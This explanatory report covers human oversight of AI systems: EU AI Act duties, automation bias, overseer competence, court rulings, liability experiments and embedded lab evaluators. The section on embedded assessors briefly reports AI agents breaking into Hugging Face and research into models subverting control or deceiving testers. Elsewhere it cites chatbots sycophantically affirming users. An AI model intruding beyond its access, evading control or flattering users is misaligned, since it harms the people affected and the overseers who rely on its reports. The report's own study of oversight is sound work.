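# Human oversight of AI systems: who should do it, what they need to understand, and how they report risk

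## What is human oversight of an AI system, and what does the law ask for?

Human oversight of an AI system means deliberately monitoring the system and intervening to reduce the harm it may do. An overseer is anyone assigned to this work, whatever their job title. The practice is older than AI, and aviation, nuclear power and industrial production have relied for decades on people to watch automatic machinery. The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires human oversight for the uses of AI it treats as most dangerous to people's health, safety or rights.

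*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between doing a task with AI, which it calls the task layer, and overseeing that work, which it calls the oversight layer. Twenty researchers in fields from computer science to law developed the framework out of a 2025 seminar. In its hospital example, AI software analyses each head CT scan for an acute haemorrhage (fresh bleeding), highlights suspect regions and gives a probability score. A radiologist then reviews the flags, interprets the images and decides how urgently to act. This is all part of the task layer. In the oversight layer, a senior radiologist audits the diagnoses and looks for faults in the software's output, while a clinical safety officer watches for drift, the change in a model's performance over time.

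The same person may both use an AI system and oversee it. A radiologist who sees that the software has missed a bleed and corrects the report is doing both. The distinction still matters for staffing, because a hospital can give its radiologists time to read scans without giving anyone time to check the software.

### A working definition

Gaube and colleagues define human oversight as a "deliberate human activity with the goal of sufficiently mitigating risks" when people use an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and they intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law indicate that they should. Because oversight must be deliberate, an organisation has to designate and train overseers, and a colleague who happens to notice a problem does not count as one. Oversight is effective under this definition if it makes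 harm less frequent and less severe, so signing every scan report is not enough if it doesn't reduce harm to patients. The definition does not specify how much reduction is sufficient.

Effective oversight can mean several things, some more demanding than others. The least demanding is handover, where a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of what it can do. The next is error detection, where the overseer spots a bad output and decides whether to override it (reject or reverse it). The most demanding is what the framework calls synergy, where the overseer corrects wrong outputs and leaves right ones alone well enough that person and machine together do better than either would alone.

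Oversight is a cycle of four steps. In the hospital, the radiologist monitors the software's output and finds a false negative, a bleed that it failed to flag. She assesses the risk to the patient, decides to override the software, and intervenes by changing the report. She then monitors what happens next, and the cycle starts again. The cycle can fail at any step. Monitoring fails if the relevant information never reaches her, or if she doesn't notice it or misreads it. Intervention fails if she lacks the authority, skill or willingness to act, or if no workable action is possible in time.

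The framework applies the same cycle at three levels, or layers. Real-time oversight deals with single outputs before they cause harm, as when the radiologist corrects one patient's report. Systemic oversight looks across many cases and changes the system or the way people use it. For example, a developer might notice drift over several weeks and retrain the model. Systemic oversight also catches problems that can't be seen in a single case, such as a system that treats one group of people worse than another. In compliance oversight, someone enforces legal and contractual obligations. A hospital compliance officer might use patient reports to order retraining. The levels are connected by escalation, which means passing a problem to someone with more authority or expertise. A radiologist can correct a report but cannot retrain the model, so they have to escalate a recurring error.

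The framework is a proposal, and the evidence for it is modest so far. Its developers made a template from it and completed the template for hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnostics. In the hiring case, they found a risk that it would be unclear which of two formally designated overseers was responsible. The exercise tested whether the template was practical and did not measure harm.

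### In the loop and on the loop

Most discussion of human oversight centers on two phrases: a human "in the loop" approves each decision, and a human "on the loop" monitors the system and steps in on exceptions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) follows this common usage. (A human "over the loop" sets objectives and reviews overall performance, which is close to systemic oversight.) But usage varies, and a 2019 definition from an EU expert group, which the web page *Human Agency and Oversight* reproduces, also counted intervention during a system's design as "on the loop".

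Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, complain that writers in different disciplines use "human in the loop" for quite different arrangements. They propose distinguishing these arrangements by the human's causal role. As *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) summarises the distinction, a human in the loop is necessary for the process to produce any output, while a human on the loop is outside the normal chain of events but can prevent, change or override the output.

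The head-scan software could work either way. If it only highlights regions and a radiologist must write every diagnosis, she is in the loop. If it sorts scans by urgency on its own and she can reorder the queue, she is on the loop. When she is busy elsewhere, no diagnosis leaves the department under the first arrangement, while the software's ranking stands under the second. Neither arrangement guarantees good oversight. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, people who must approve everything tend to rubber-stamp when volume is high, and people who monitor for exceptions become less vigilant over time. Baum and Laux also argue that being in the right causal position is typically necessary for effective oversight but not sufficient.

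### Automation bias

Position is not enough, partly because of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. This can lead to an error of commission, such as when a clinician treats a bleed that the software flagged even though the image shows none. It can also lead to an error of omission, such as when the software flags nothing and she misses a bleed she would have found unaided.

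*TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a report by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the EU institutions' privacy regulator, describes an experiment published in 2023 that measured the effect in medical imaging. In the experiment, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with an AI suggestion on the standard scale for how suspicious a finding looks. When the suggestion was wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, even among those with more experience.

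The EDPS's other example is weaker. In 2017 Durham Constabulary, an English police force, introduced a tool that sorted suspects by their risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision but frequently followed the tool. The EDPS calls this a classic case of automation bias, but frequent agreement is reasonable if the tool is usually right. Evidence of bias would be officers following the tool against good evidence, and the mammogram experiment included that kind of test.

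The example is weak, but the practical point still holds. If a person accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the decision is in effect automated, no matter who signs it. The EDPS therefore advises organisations whose staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations to treat that system as if it made the decisions alone.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act divides the work between two organisations: the provider, which develops an AI system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it in its own work. The main duties concern high-risk AI systems. These include systems for listed uses such as employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services, as well as AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

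Under the European Commission's consolidated *Article 14*, high-risk AI systems must be designed, including with suitable interface tools, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights during normal use or reasonably foreseeable misuse. Oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build them into the system, specify them for the deployer to carry out, or both.

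Article 14(4) then lists what the provider must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it well enough to detect and deal with anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias, which the Act names explicitly;
- interpret the output correctly, with whatever interpretation tools are available;
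- decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation, or bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or similar procedure.

The list covers much of the cycle of monitoring, assessing, deciding and intervening. Its second item is noticeably thin. An overseer who knows about automation bias may be as prone to it as anyone else, and the wording stops at awareness. (For remote biometric identification, such as face recognition at a distance, Article 14(5) adds a check by two people, with exceptions.)

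Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, paragraph 2, deployers must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Under paragraph 3, they may organise their own resources to do this. The two articles depend on each other, because a stop button is no use to someone who isn't allowed to press it, and even a well-trained overseer can do little if the system gives no information about its errors.

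Baum and Laux warn against confusing oversight under Article 14 with an older European rule. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts significant decisions about people "based solely on automated processing", and many lawyers read it as requiring a human in the loop. On Baum and Laux's analysis, Article 14 requires a structurally different kind of involvement, so a deployer that has a person sign off on decisions has not automatically provided oversight of the system.

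### What changed in July 2026

Neither Article 14 nor Article 26(2) applies yet. Both were due to take effect for the listed uses on 2 August 2026, but a week earlier an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force and postponed them without changing their wording. According to the official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, they were postponed because technical standards, guidance and the national authorities that would enforce the rules were late.

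| Duty | Who bears it | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Article 4: AI literacy | Providers and deployers of AI systems generally | Since 2 February 2025; softer wording since 27 July 2026 |
| Article 14: design for oversight | Providers of high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring; 2 August 2028 for regulated products such as medical devices |
| Article 26(2): competent overseers | Deployers of high-risk systems | Same two dates |

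The head-scan software is a medical device, so the later date would normally apply to it. A high-risk system already on the market when its date arrives must comply only if its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The amendment also allows the Commission to limit several requirements, including Article 14, for products covered by sector laws that protect people at least as well.

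The amendment changed the substance of Article 4, which concerns AI literacy, meaning the skills and understanding that people need to use AI in an informed way and recognise its risks. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets the old and new texts side by side. Providers and deployers previously had to take measures "to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff and others who operate AI on their behalf. They must now take measures "to support the development of AI literacy", and a new sentence adds that they need not guarantee any specific level for any individual. A summary by the law firm White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), still refers to developing "a sufficient level", a phrase that the enacted article no longer contains.

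Legislators justified the change by the burden on companies. Recital 8, reproduced in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, cites compliance costs, particularly for smaller firms, and says organisations should pursue literacy whether or not the law requires it. Companies still have a duty, and its enforcement began on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains in *AI literacy* that companies need no certificate, standard course or AI officer. It recommends that they keep records, however, because a lack of literacy can count as a breach of the duty of care, especially where harm results. Even so, only the least specific of the three provisions is in force in December 2026.

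### How much competence is enough?

In British law, a person's involvement in a decision helps determine whether the restrictions on automated decisions apply at all. The law firm Simmons & Simmons, in *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (October 2025), described "meaningful" and "effective" oversight as central to how Article 22 defines automated decisions in both the UK and EU versions of the GDPR. Under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, the British rule now explicitly depends on whether a decision had "meaningful human involvement". The AI Act's oversight duty depends instead on the system's high-risk status, however many people take part in the decision.

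Article 26(2) of the AI Act requires overseers to have the "necessary" competence but does not define how much is necessary. It sets no qualification, number of training hours or test, and no minimum share of errors that an overseer should be able to catch. This is arguably reasonable, since a fixed requirement that suited a radiologist would make little sense for a recruiter. But it means that a deployer can appoint someone in good faith and have no legal standard for judging whether that person is competent enough.

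Technical standards could supply some of the missing detail. On 7 August 2026, the German standards body DIN published a draft European standard on human oversight, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), which was open for public comment until 7 October. The draft's table of contents includes training material for overseers and testing for automation bias, which goes a step beyond the awareness the Act calls for. The only heading that mentions competency requirements concerns the people who manually review remote biometric identifications.

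## Who should be appointed, and with what powers?

Article 26(2) leaves deployers to work out what competence and authority mean in a particular job. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to do that. The researchers, who come from law, psychology, philosophy and computer science, take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They argue that an overseer must meet all four of these conditions to be effective: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

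### Four ways to fail

The hiring system that Gaube and colleagues use as an example shows how each condition can fail by itself. Applicants record video answers to interview questions, and the software transcribes the answers and scores each applicant's fit from 0 to 100. Poor audio causes transcription errors, especially for applicants whose first language is not English, and these errors can lower an applicant's score. A hiring manager is supposed to catch these errors. Suppose she meets all the conditions but one.

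Causal power is the ability to make a real difference to the system or its effects. Without it, the manager can notice that a bad microphone has ruined an applicant's transcript and mark the score as unreliable, but the software has already sent the rejection and nobody reads her note. Sterz and colleagues call such a choice a pseudo-option. Another of their examples is a stop button that doesn't work. Halting a whole production line is a real option, even if it is unattractive.

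Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to tell when to act and what to do. In this version the manager can reject any score, but her screen shows only the number, with no recording or transcript, so she can't tell a weak answer from a garbled one. She needs only as much knowledge as the task requires.

Self-control means being able to choose any available course of action and carry it through. If the manager has the recordings and the power to act, but must check 200 interviews in a day, she may be unable to keep her mind on them by mid-afternoon. The fault can lie in the job itself. Sterz and colleagues describe someone watching over a fleet of autonomous vehicles, work so dull that a normal person's attention drifts. (Exhaustion also affects what people notice, so self-control and epistemic access often fail together.)

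An overseer has fitting intentions if they want to reduce the risk and give due weight to other people's interests. A manager who sees the garbled transcript, can correct it and is alert may still leave the score unchanged because her boss judges her on how fast she fills posts. At worst, an overseer can use the position to do harm, for example by overriding a university admissions system whenever it ranks people of colour highly.

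On this account, anyone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for reducing the risk, and an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with fitting intentions. Competence matters only through its effect on the four conditions, so it is not a separate one. The account rests on conceptual argument and leaves open how much knowledge or power is "sufficient" in a given job. Sterz and colleagues say this vagueness is intentional, since the amount needed differs between a factory robot and an admissions tool. But it makes the conditions better for identifying why an arrangement will fail than for certifying that one will succeed.

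The AI Act only partly covers these conditions. Article 14(4) covers understanding the system, overriding it and stopping it, which correspond roughly to epistemic access, causal power and self-control. Sterz and colleagues find little in the Act that corresponds to fitting intentions, apart from the penalties that give people a reason to comply. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) argues that motivating, satisfying work makes the right intentions more likely, but concedes that designers may not be able to stop people with conflicting interests from overseeing badly. The deployer should therefore deal with conflicts of interest when it chooses the person.

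### The candidates

No candidate meets all four conditions well. The people closest to individual cases usually have the least power over the system, and those who could withdraw the system from use rarely see any cases.

| Candidate | Can see | Can stop | Conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system's own user | Each case, including facts the system never received | A single output | Targets for speed; reluctance to reopen their own decisions |
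| Senior specialist | A sample of cases, including disputed ones | Outputs and colleagues' decisions | Loyalty to colleagues; other duties |
| Dedicated monitoring team | Error rates, drift and differences between groups | The system, if the deployer gives them that power | Pressure to look useful |
| Compliance officer | Logs, audits and complaints | Use of the system, by suspending it or ordering changes | Protecting the organisation from penalties |
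| Chief AI officer | All of the organisation's AI systems, in outline | Purchases and rollouts | Often also responsible for spreading AI |
| Board committee | Summaries from management | Any system, and its budget | Savings that the system brings |
| Outside assessor | Whatever the contract allows | Usually nothing directly | Dependence on the organisation for access or money |

The user is the natural choice for catching single errors, and is often the only person who could do so in time. But users also have their own work to do. Sterz and colleagues describe a human resources manager who must invite only the best candidates to interview and must also prevent unfairness. These duties conflict if the only way to correct an unfair ranking is to invite people who look less suitable on paper. This is a practical worry because European Commission research has found that professionals tend to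 put company interests above fairness.

The conflict largely disappears in one of Gaube and colleagues' examples, in which people with type 1 diabetes oversee their own automated insulin pumps. They can override a suggested dose or switch the automation off, and they have every reason to want the pump to work safely. They can still have lapses in attention despite these good intentions, and Gaube and colleagues list alarm fatigue and trusting the device over physical symptoms among the risks.

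A monitoring team can discover that scores for non-native speakers have fallen over a month, which no single interview would reveal, but it may not know why a particular applicant deserved better. If the job is badly designed, the team may also intervene needlessly. Sterz and colleagues mention overseers who override outputs to feel needed.

In Gaube and colleagues' air traffic control example, compliance officers can demand evidence, order corrections and suspend systems or individuals, and the organisation clearly separates them from the people who run operations. That separation matters more than the job title. A chief AI officer, the executive in charge of AI across an organisation, may outrank a compliance officer and still be a worse overseer. In an April 2025 memorandum, for example, the White House asked the chief AI officers of US federal agencies to promote the use of AI as well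 as manage its risks.

Committees are too slow to decide individual cases, but they can decide what a system should be used for. In the hospital example from the same framework, a radiology governance committee limits the software to certain patient groups. A board committee could set similar limits for a whole company, as long as someone other than the system's sponsor reports problems to it.

For most high-risk systems, it seems sensible to appoint at least two kinds of overseer: users with the time and authority to reject outputs, and someone outside their line of management who can see the overall pattern of outputs and suspend the system. A small firm may have to hire the second kind from outside the company.

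### One overseer or several?

The AI Act requires more than one person only for remote biometric identification systems, such as face recognition. Under Article 14(5), a deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people with the necessary authority have separately verified and confirmed it. One of them may be the system's operator. The rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate, although a false match in these fields can do great damage.

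The value of a second check depends on the reviewers working separately. Suppose, for illustration, that each reviewer misses one false match in five. If they judge independently, both will miss it only one time in 25 (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04). If the second simply follows the first, the pair still misses one in five. Independent review can also increase false overrides, meaning overrides of correct outputs. If each reviewer wrongly rejects one correct match in ten, and either can block a match, together they will reject 19 in 100 correct matches (1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19). That is probably acceptable when a false match could lead to the arrest of an innocent person. It would be harder to justify for urgent head scans, where a wrongly rejected warning could lead to a patient's death.

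Adding overseers can also make each of them less careful. When it is unclear which of two overseers is responsible, each can leave the job to the other, as could happen in Gaube and colleagues' hiring example. The example has three overseers: the hiring manager, a technician who watches overall performance and a compliance officer who assesses possible unfairness. The technician and the compliance officer can both stop the scoring software. All three report problems to one another, and their instructions let them decide whether to intervene. A technician who sees scores for one group falling could report it and expect the compliance officer to act, while the compliance officer waits for the technician to confirm a fault. The software would keep running, even though neither had broken an instruction. A simple remedy is to name one person who must act on each kind of problem.

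Banks (2026) argues in *Humans-around-the-loop* that the quality of oversight depends mainly on relationships between people: among the professionals who use a system, between them and its developers, and between them and the people their decisions affect. Banks therefore thinks it is a mistake to focus on a designated person and a machine. The essay draws on research which found that expertise in fields such as radiology, policing and law arises from interaction with others and is not simply an individual trait. If so, a professional's ability to oversee a system will weaken when she stops consulting colleagues.

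Banks argues that AI could cause that, because a precise-looking risk score gives an impression of certainty and makes a second opinion seem unnecessary. Chatbots may add to the problem. In a study that Banks cites, leading language models affirmed their users' judgments 49 percent more often than humans did, and users preferred the models that did so. Working with developers also matters, because users can help to choose data, design monitoring and explain how the work is really done, and because fixing a biased system often requires changes that no user can make alone.

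The essay makes a plausible case that an isolated overseer does the job poorly, but its evidence is indirect. Neither the research on expertise nor the study of chatbots measured how many AI errors people caught. Relationships also can't replace a named overseer, because a group that discusses problems but has nobody responsible for acting on them would repeat the problem in the hiring example. A deployer can address both concerns by naming an overseer and giving that person colleagues to consult, a contact at the developer and a way to hear from rejected applicants.

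### What authority means in law

Courts have had to decide whether a person was meaningfully involved in a decision, mostly under Article 22 of the GDPR, the rule on solely automated decisions. Under guidance that European data protection regulators adopted in 2018, a human review counts only if it is more than a token gesture and the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the decision.

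In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a SCHUFA score. The lender had made the final decision, but the court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise people could lose their protection against automated decisions whenever one company calculated a score and another acted on it.

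The judgment makes it harder to decide whom to appoint. A loan officer can decline to follow a credit score but can't correct it, while someone at the credit agency could correct it but never meets the applicant. If lenders depend heavily on the score, appointing an overseer only at the lender is not enough.

Two Amsterdam courts have ruled on how much a human reviewer must do. Uber had accused several drivers of fraud and removed them from its app. The company said that a specialist team investigated signals from its software, and that two team members had to agree before it dismissed a driver. In March 2021 the district court accepted this as human involvement. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed in April 2023, finding that the team's part was little more than symbolic. Uber had not shown what qualifications the reviewers had, and nobody had discussed the accusations with the drivers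 in person.

So two signatures did not amount to oversight, even though a rule required both. The appeal court looked for people who knew enough to judge the case and could change the result, which is close to Sterz and colleagues' conditions. These judgments interpret the GDPR, not the AI Act, but a deployer that relies on its overseers would still be wise to keep evidence of who they were and what they examined.

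### Who takes the blame?

People are sometimes blamed for a system's failures even though they lack real authority over it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

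The aftermath of a 2018 crash in Arizona partly fits the description. One of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. The safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment, while prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company. Federal investigators blamed the driver's inattention but also faulted Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about the complacency that automation encourages.

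According to Sterz and colleagues, it is wrong to hold someone responsible for a harm she had no power to prevent. Overseers seem to sense this. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants oversaw a drone that crashed. Those who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash, than those who had one. Their judgment is fair, but it suggests that an organisation that gives its overseers options but no meaningful choice may also make them feel less responsible.

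The best evidence on blame comes from medicine, where a doctor with full authority to override an AI system may still face greater legal risk for doing so. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes simulated malpractice cases in which a radiologist missed something serious on a CT scan. When AI had flagged a brain bleed and the radiologist rejected the finding, 72.9% of mock jurors sided with the patient, as did 78.7% in a similar case about lung cancer. In both cases, jurors sided with the patient less often if the AI had agreed with the radiologist. They were also more lenient towards a radiologist who had disagreed with the AI if they learned how often it was wrong.

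The way a hospital organises the work also matters. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026) describes an experiment in which 282 mock jurors considered the case of the missed brain bleed. When the radiologist read the scan only once, after the AI had flagged it, nearly 75% of jurors found that she had failed in her duty of care. When she read it before seeing the AI's result and again afterwards, 53% did. She missed the bleed in both versions, so the jurors were responding to the procedure. Reading the scan first without AI may also help her form an independent judgment, but it takes time that many departments don't have.

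Jurors may not object to overriding AI advice as such. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) asked 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians to rate the reasonableness of a doctor's decision on a seven-point scale. The physicians' views matter because German courts rely heavily on independent medical experts. In the scenario, chemotherapy had harmed a cancer patient. An AI had recommended either the standard dose or an unusual one, and the doctor had accepted or rejected the advice.

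When the AI recommended standard care, all three groups judged a doctor who rejected the advice less reasonable than one who accepted it. Among US adults, the average reasonableness rating was 5.45 for accepting and 4.74 for rejecting. But a doctor who rejects standard advice departs from medical custom as well as from the AI, so the lower ratings could reflect either or both. When the AI recommended an unusual dose, doctors who accepted it and doctors who rejected it received statistically equivalent ratings.

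Another comparison in the same data better isolates the effect of disagreeing with the AI, because the patient received the standard dose in both scenarios. In one, the doctor followed the AI, and in the other, the doctor overrode it. US adults rated the doctor who followed the AI at 5.45 and the one who overrode it at 5.03. The difference was smaller among German adults, at 5.24 and 4.94, and not statistically significant among the German physicians. Laypeople therefore seem to rate doctors somewhat lower for overriding AI, even when the doctors stick to normal practice. The surveys date from 2023 and 2024, and attitudes to AI may have shifted since.

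None of these experiments measured whether doctors override AI less often as a result. Grayson Baird, a co-author of the study that Penn State describes, believes they have reason to do so because "the cost of disagreeing with it is too high". The effect is likely to be uneven, since a radiologist has a strong legal reason not to dismiss a warning from AI, while a missed finding looks more forgivable if the AI missed it too. Bettelheim reports a concern about defensive medicine, in which doctors order extra scans to protect themselves. Some of those scans will find disease, but others will cause expense and anxiety without any benefit.

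In November 2026 the American Medical Association called for laws to shield clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients. It also wants developers to carry insurance and disclose performance data. A shield would reduce doctors' legal risk when they reasonably override the AI, but a broad one could also protect doctors who accept its output without checking it. Sterz and colleagues expect accountability to both help and hinder oversight. It can make overseers more attentive, but if they must file a report for every override, some will let a doubtful output pass. Under a better rule, doctors would justify their judgment in the same way whether or not they agreed with the AI.

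### Outside assessors inside AI companies

In autumn 2026, two leading AI developers began to bring outside assessors into their offices. These assessors examine how a provider trains, tests and uses its models, which a hospital or an employer cannot see. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for covert misbehaviour, argues for this approach in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Until recently, outsiders often tested only the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo argues that such tests could not have caught the incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo hoped to become an embedded evaluator itself, so it had an interest in the conclusion, but the point about timing is sound.

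Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, had begun receiving "employee-like access". Anthropic says evaluators need expertise and independence, and should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. A Ukrainian news report (Сизов, 2026) describes the terms. Six METR staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk teams, and Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them. METR publishes its own findings, and Anthropic cannot veto them, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories such as customer data and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

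OpenAI's arrangement is more limited. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) named four assessors on 16 November: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months inside OpenAI, investigating whether models try to subvert the methods meant to control them. Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (2026) describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception.

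The right to publish is a gain, because when METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the report. Evaluators' access is more disputed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but argues that the scheme falls short of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's September pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees.

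Critics also doubt that the assessors are independent or powerful enough. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers no, arguing that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it grants. The essay appeared a month before the October terms, which address part of the criticism by ruling out a veto on publication but do not address revocation. Anthropic compares its scheme to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but METR is there by agreement and lacks the legal authority those examiners have.

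Embedded assessors have what Sterz and colleagues would call good epistemic access but little causal power. They can publish their findings, which may lead governments and customers to put pressure on the company, but nothing in the published terms of their arrangements lets them halt a training run or a release. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such schemes may achieve little if the findings have little influence on a company's decisions.

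Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there is also no settled system for funding embedded evaluators, and that there are no standards yet for what they should see or how they should report. Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting firm that will also evaluate Anthropic's models, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. An assessor that owns no shares in a company can still lose a great deal if the company ends the arrangement.

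## What must an overseer know, and can it be taught and kept?

An overseer can have full authority over an AI system and still miss its errors for lack of competence. The AI Act asks for "necessary" competence, which could mean at least four things:

- Knowledge of the subject. A radiologist who can find a small bleed unaided has grounds to disagree with software that failed to flag it.
- Knowledge of the system's limits and typical errors. A hiring manager who knows that bad audio can lower scores will open the recording when a score looks odd.
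- Awareness of one's own tendency to defer. A loan officer who notices that he has agreed with the last 50 credit scores can judge the next application before looking at the score.
- Practised skill in intervening. Someone whose insulin pump suggests a dangerous dose must be able to switch off the automation and work out a safe dose without it.

Whether an overseer meets Sterz and colleagues' condition of epistemic access depends mostly on how well they know the subject and the system. Different overseers need different mixtures of the two. In Gaube and colleagues' hiring example, the hiring manager is trained to judge applicants and to use the software as decision support, the technician to assess technical benchmarks, and the compliance officer to assess fairness.

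Some typical errors are harder to guess than those caused by bad audio. *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (2026) describes an experiment on AI literacy in which people ranked items in a survival scenario and then received advice from an AI assistant. The more of a user's mistakes the assistant repeated, the worse its advice and the user's final ranking tended to be. An overseer who doesn't know that assistants repeat users' mistakes may treat an assistant's agreement as an independent opinion.

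### Which part predicts catching errors?

Knowledge of the subject has the best evidence behind it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, breaks down the 2023 mammogram experiment by the radiologists' experience. When the AI's suggestion was right, all three experience groups rated about 80% of mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, accuracy rose with experience, but even very experienced radiologists got only 45.5% right, compared with 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists and 19.8% for inexperienced ones.

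The figures are probably worse than in ordinary practice, because the researchers simulated the AI, made its first ten suggestions correct to build trust, and then made 12 of the next 40 wrong. Experience may also bring the confidence to disagree, not just knowledge. But *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a second simulation, had a similar result. Among 20 radiology residents, those at the higher of two training levels had about 91% lower odds of showing automation bias. That sample is small, and the residents worked from written descriptions of images. In software, too, people with more programming skill catch more defects in AI agents' work, but people with more experience of the agents do not.

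The case for general knowledge of AI is weaker. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Respondents had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. Most then received a recommendation, randomly right or wrong and attributed to either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and could change their answer. Among those advised by AI, people with the least AI background switched about 20% of the time. The rate rose to a peak of 25% among people with more background, then fell to 16% among those with the most.

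Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident in it, and that more knowledge corrects this. Their data only partly support that conclusion. The switching rates combine switches to correct advice, which are sensible, with switches to wrong advice. The measure of AI background is mostly familiarity and experience, and a quiz counts for only a fifth of it. Only 25 of 9,016 respondents answered both quiz questions fully correctly, so the survey provides little evidence about real experts.

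More recent research gives less reason to expect knowledge of AI to prevent overconfidence. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* describes a study in which more AI-literate users were more overconfident about their own performance with AI.

People also seem to be poor judges of when they have deferred too much. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, 185 medical students ranked possible diagnoses before and after using AI. Accuracy improved for 65 students and worsened for 26. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than did students whose accuracy hadn't changed, so they could apparently tell that it had changed their minds but not whether it had helped.

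None of these studies measured all four parts of competence in the same people, so any ranking of them is tentative. For checking single outputs, a deployer's reasonable first choice is someone who could do the task unaided. For systemic oversight, where problems such as drift appear only in statistics, knowledge of the system may matter more.

### What can training achieve?

The simplest training is a paragraph of instructions. In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) tested two versions of such instructions on 93 people, 90% of them full-time students, who played human resources staff. For each of two jobs, participants picked the best five of ten applicants using a dashboard that scored the applicants. The researchers planted three errors per job. The dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement and underrated a third because it failed to recognise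 an academic title.

One group read a warning that similar systems make errors and an instruction to check the dashboard's assessments. Another read that they were responsible for the decision under the GDPR and would have to explain their reasoning. A control group read only a basic description of the dashboard.

The warning made people check more. For the first job, the warned group opened an average of 15 detailed applicant pages, compared with 8 in the control group. But they did not choose better applicants. All three groups averaged between 4.1 and 4.5 of the five right applicants, which left little room for improvement. Participants who checked more did tend to choose better. The reminder of responsibility made people feel more responsible, but they didn't check significantly more. As one possible explanation, Kupfer and colleagues cite earlier research showing that people perform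 better when they are responsible for how they decide than when they are responsible for the outcome.

Letting trainees see a system fail may work better than telling them it can fail. In older process-control experiments that Kupfer and colleagues review, people who encountered system errors during training relied on the system less afterwards.

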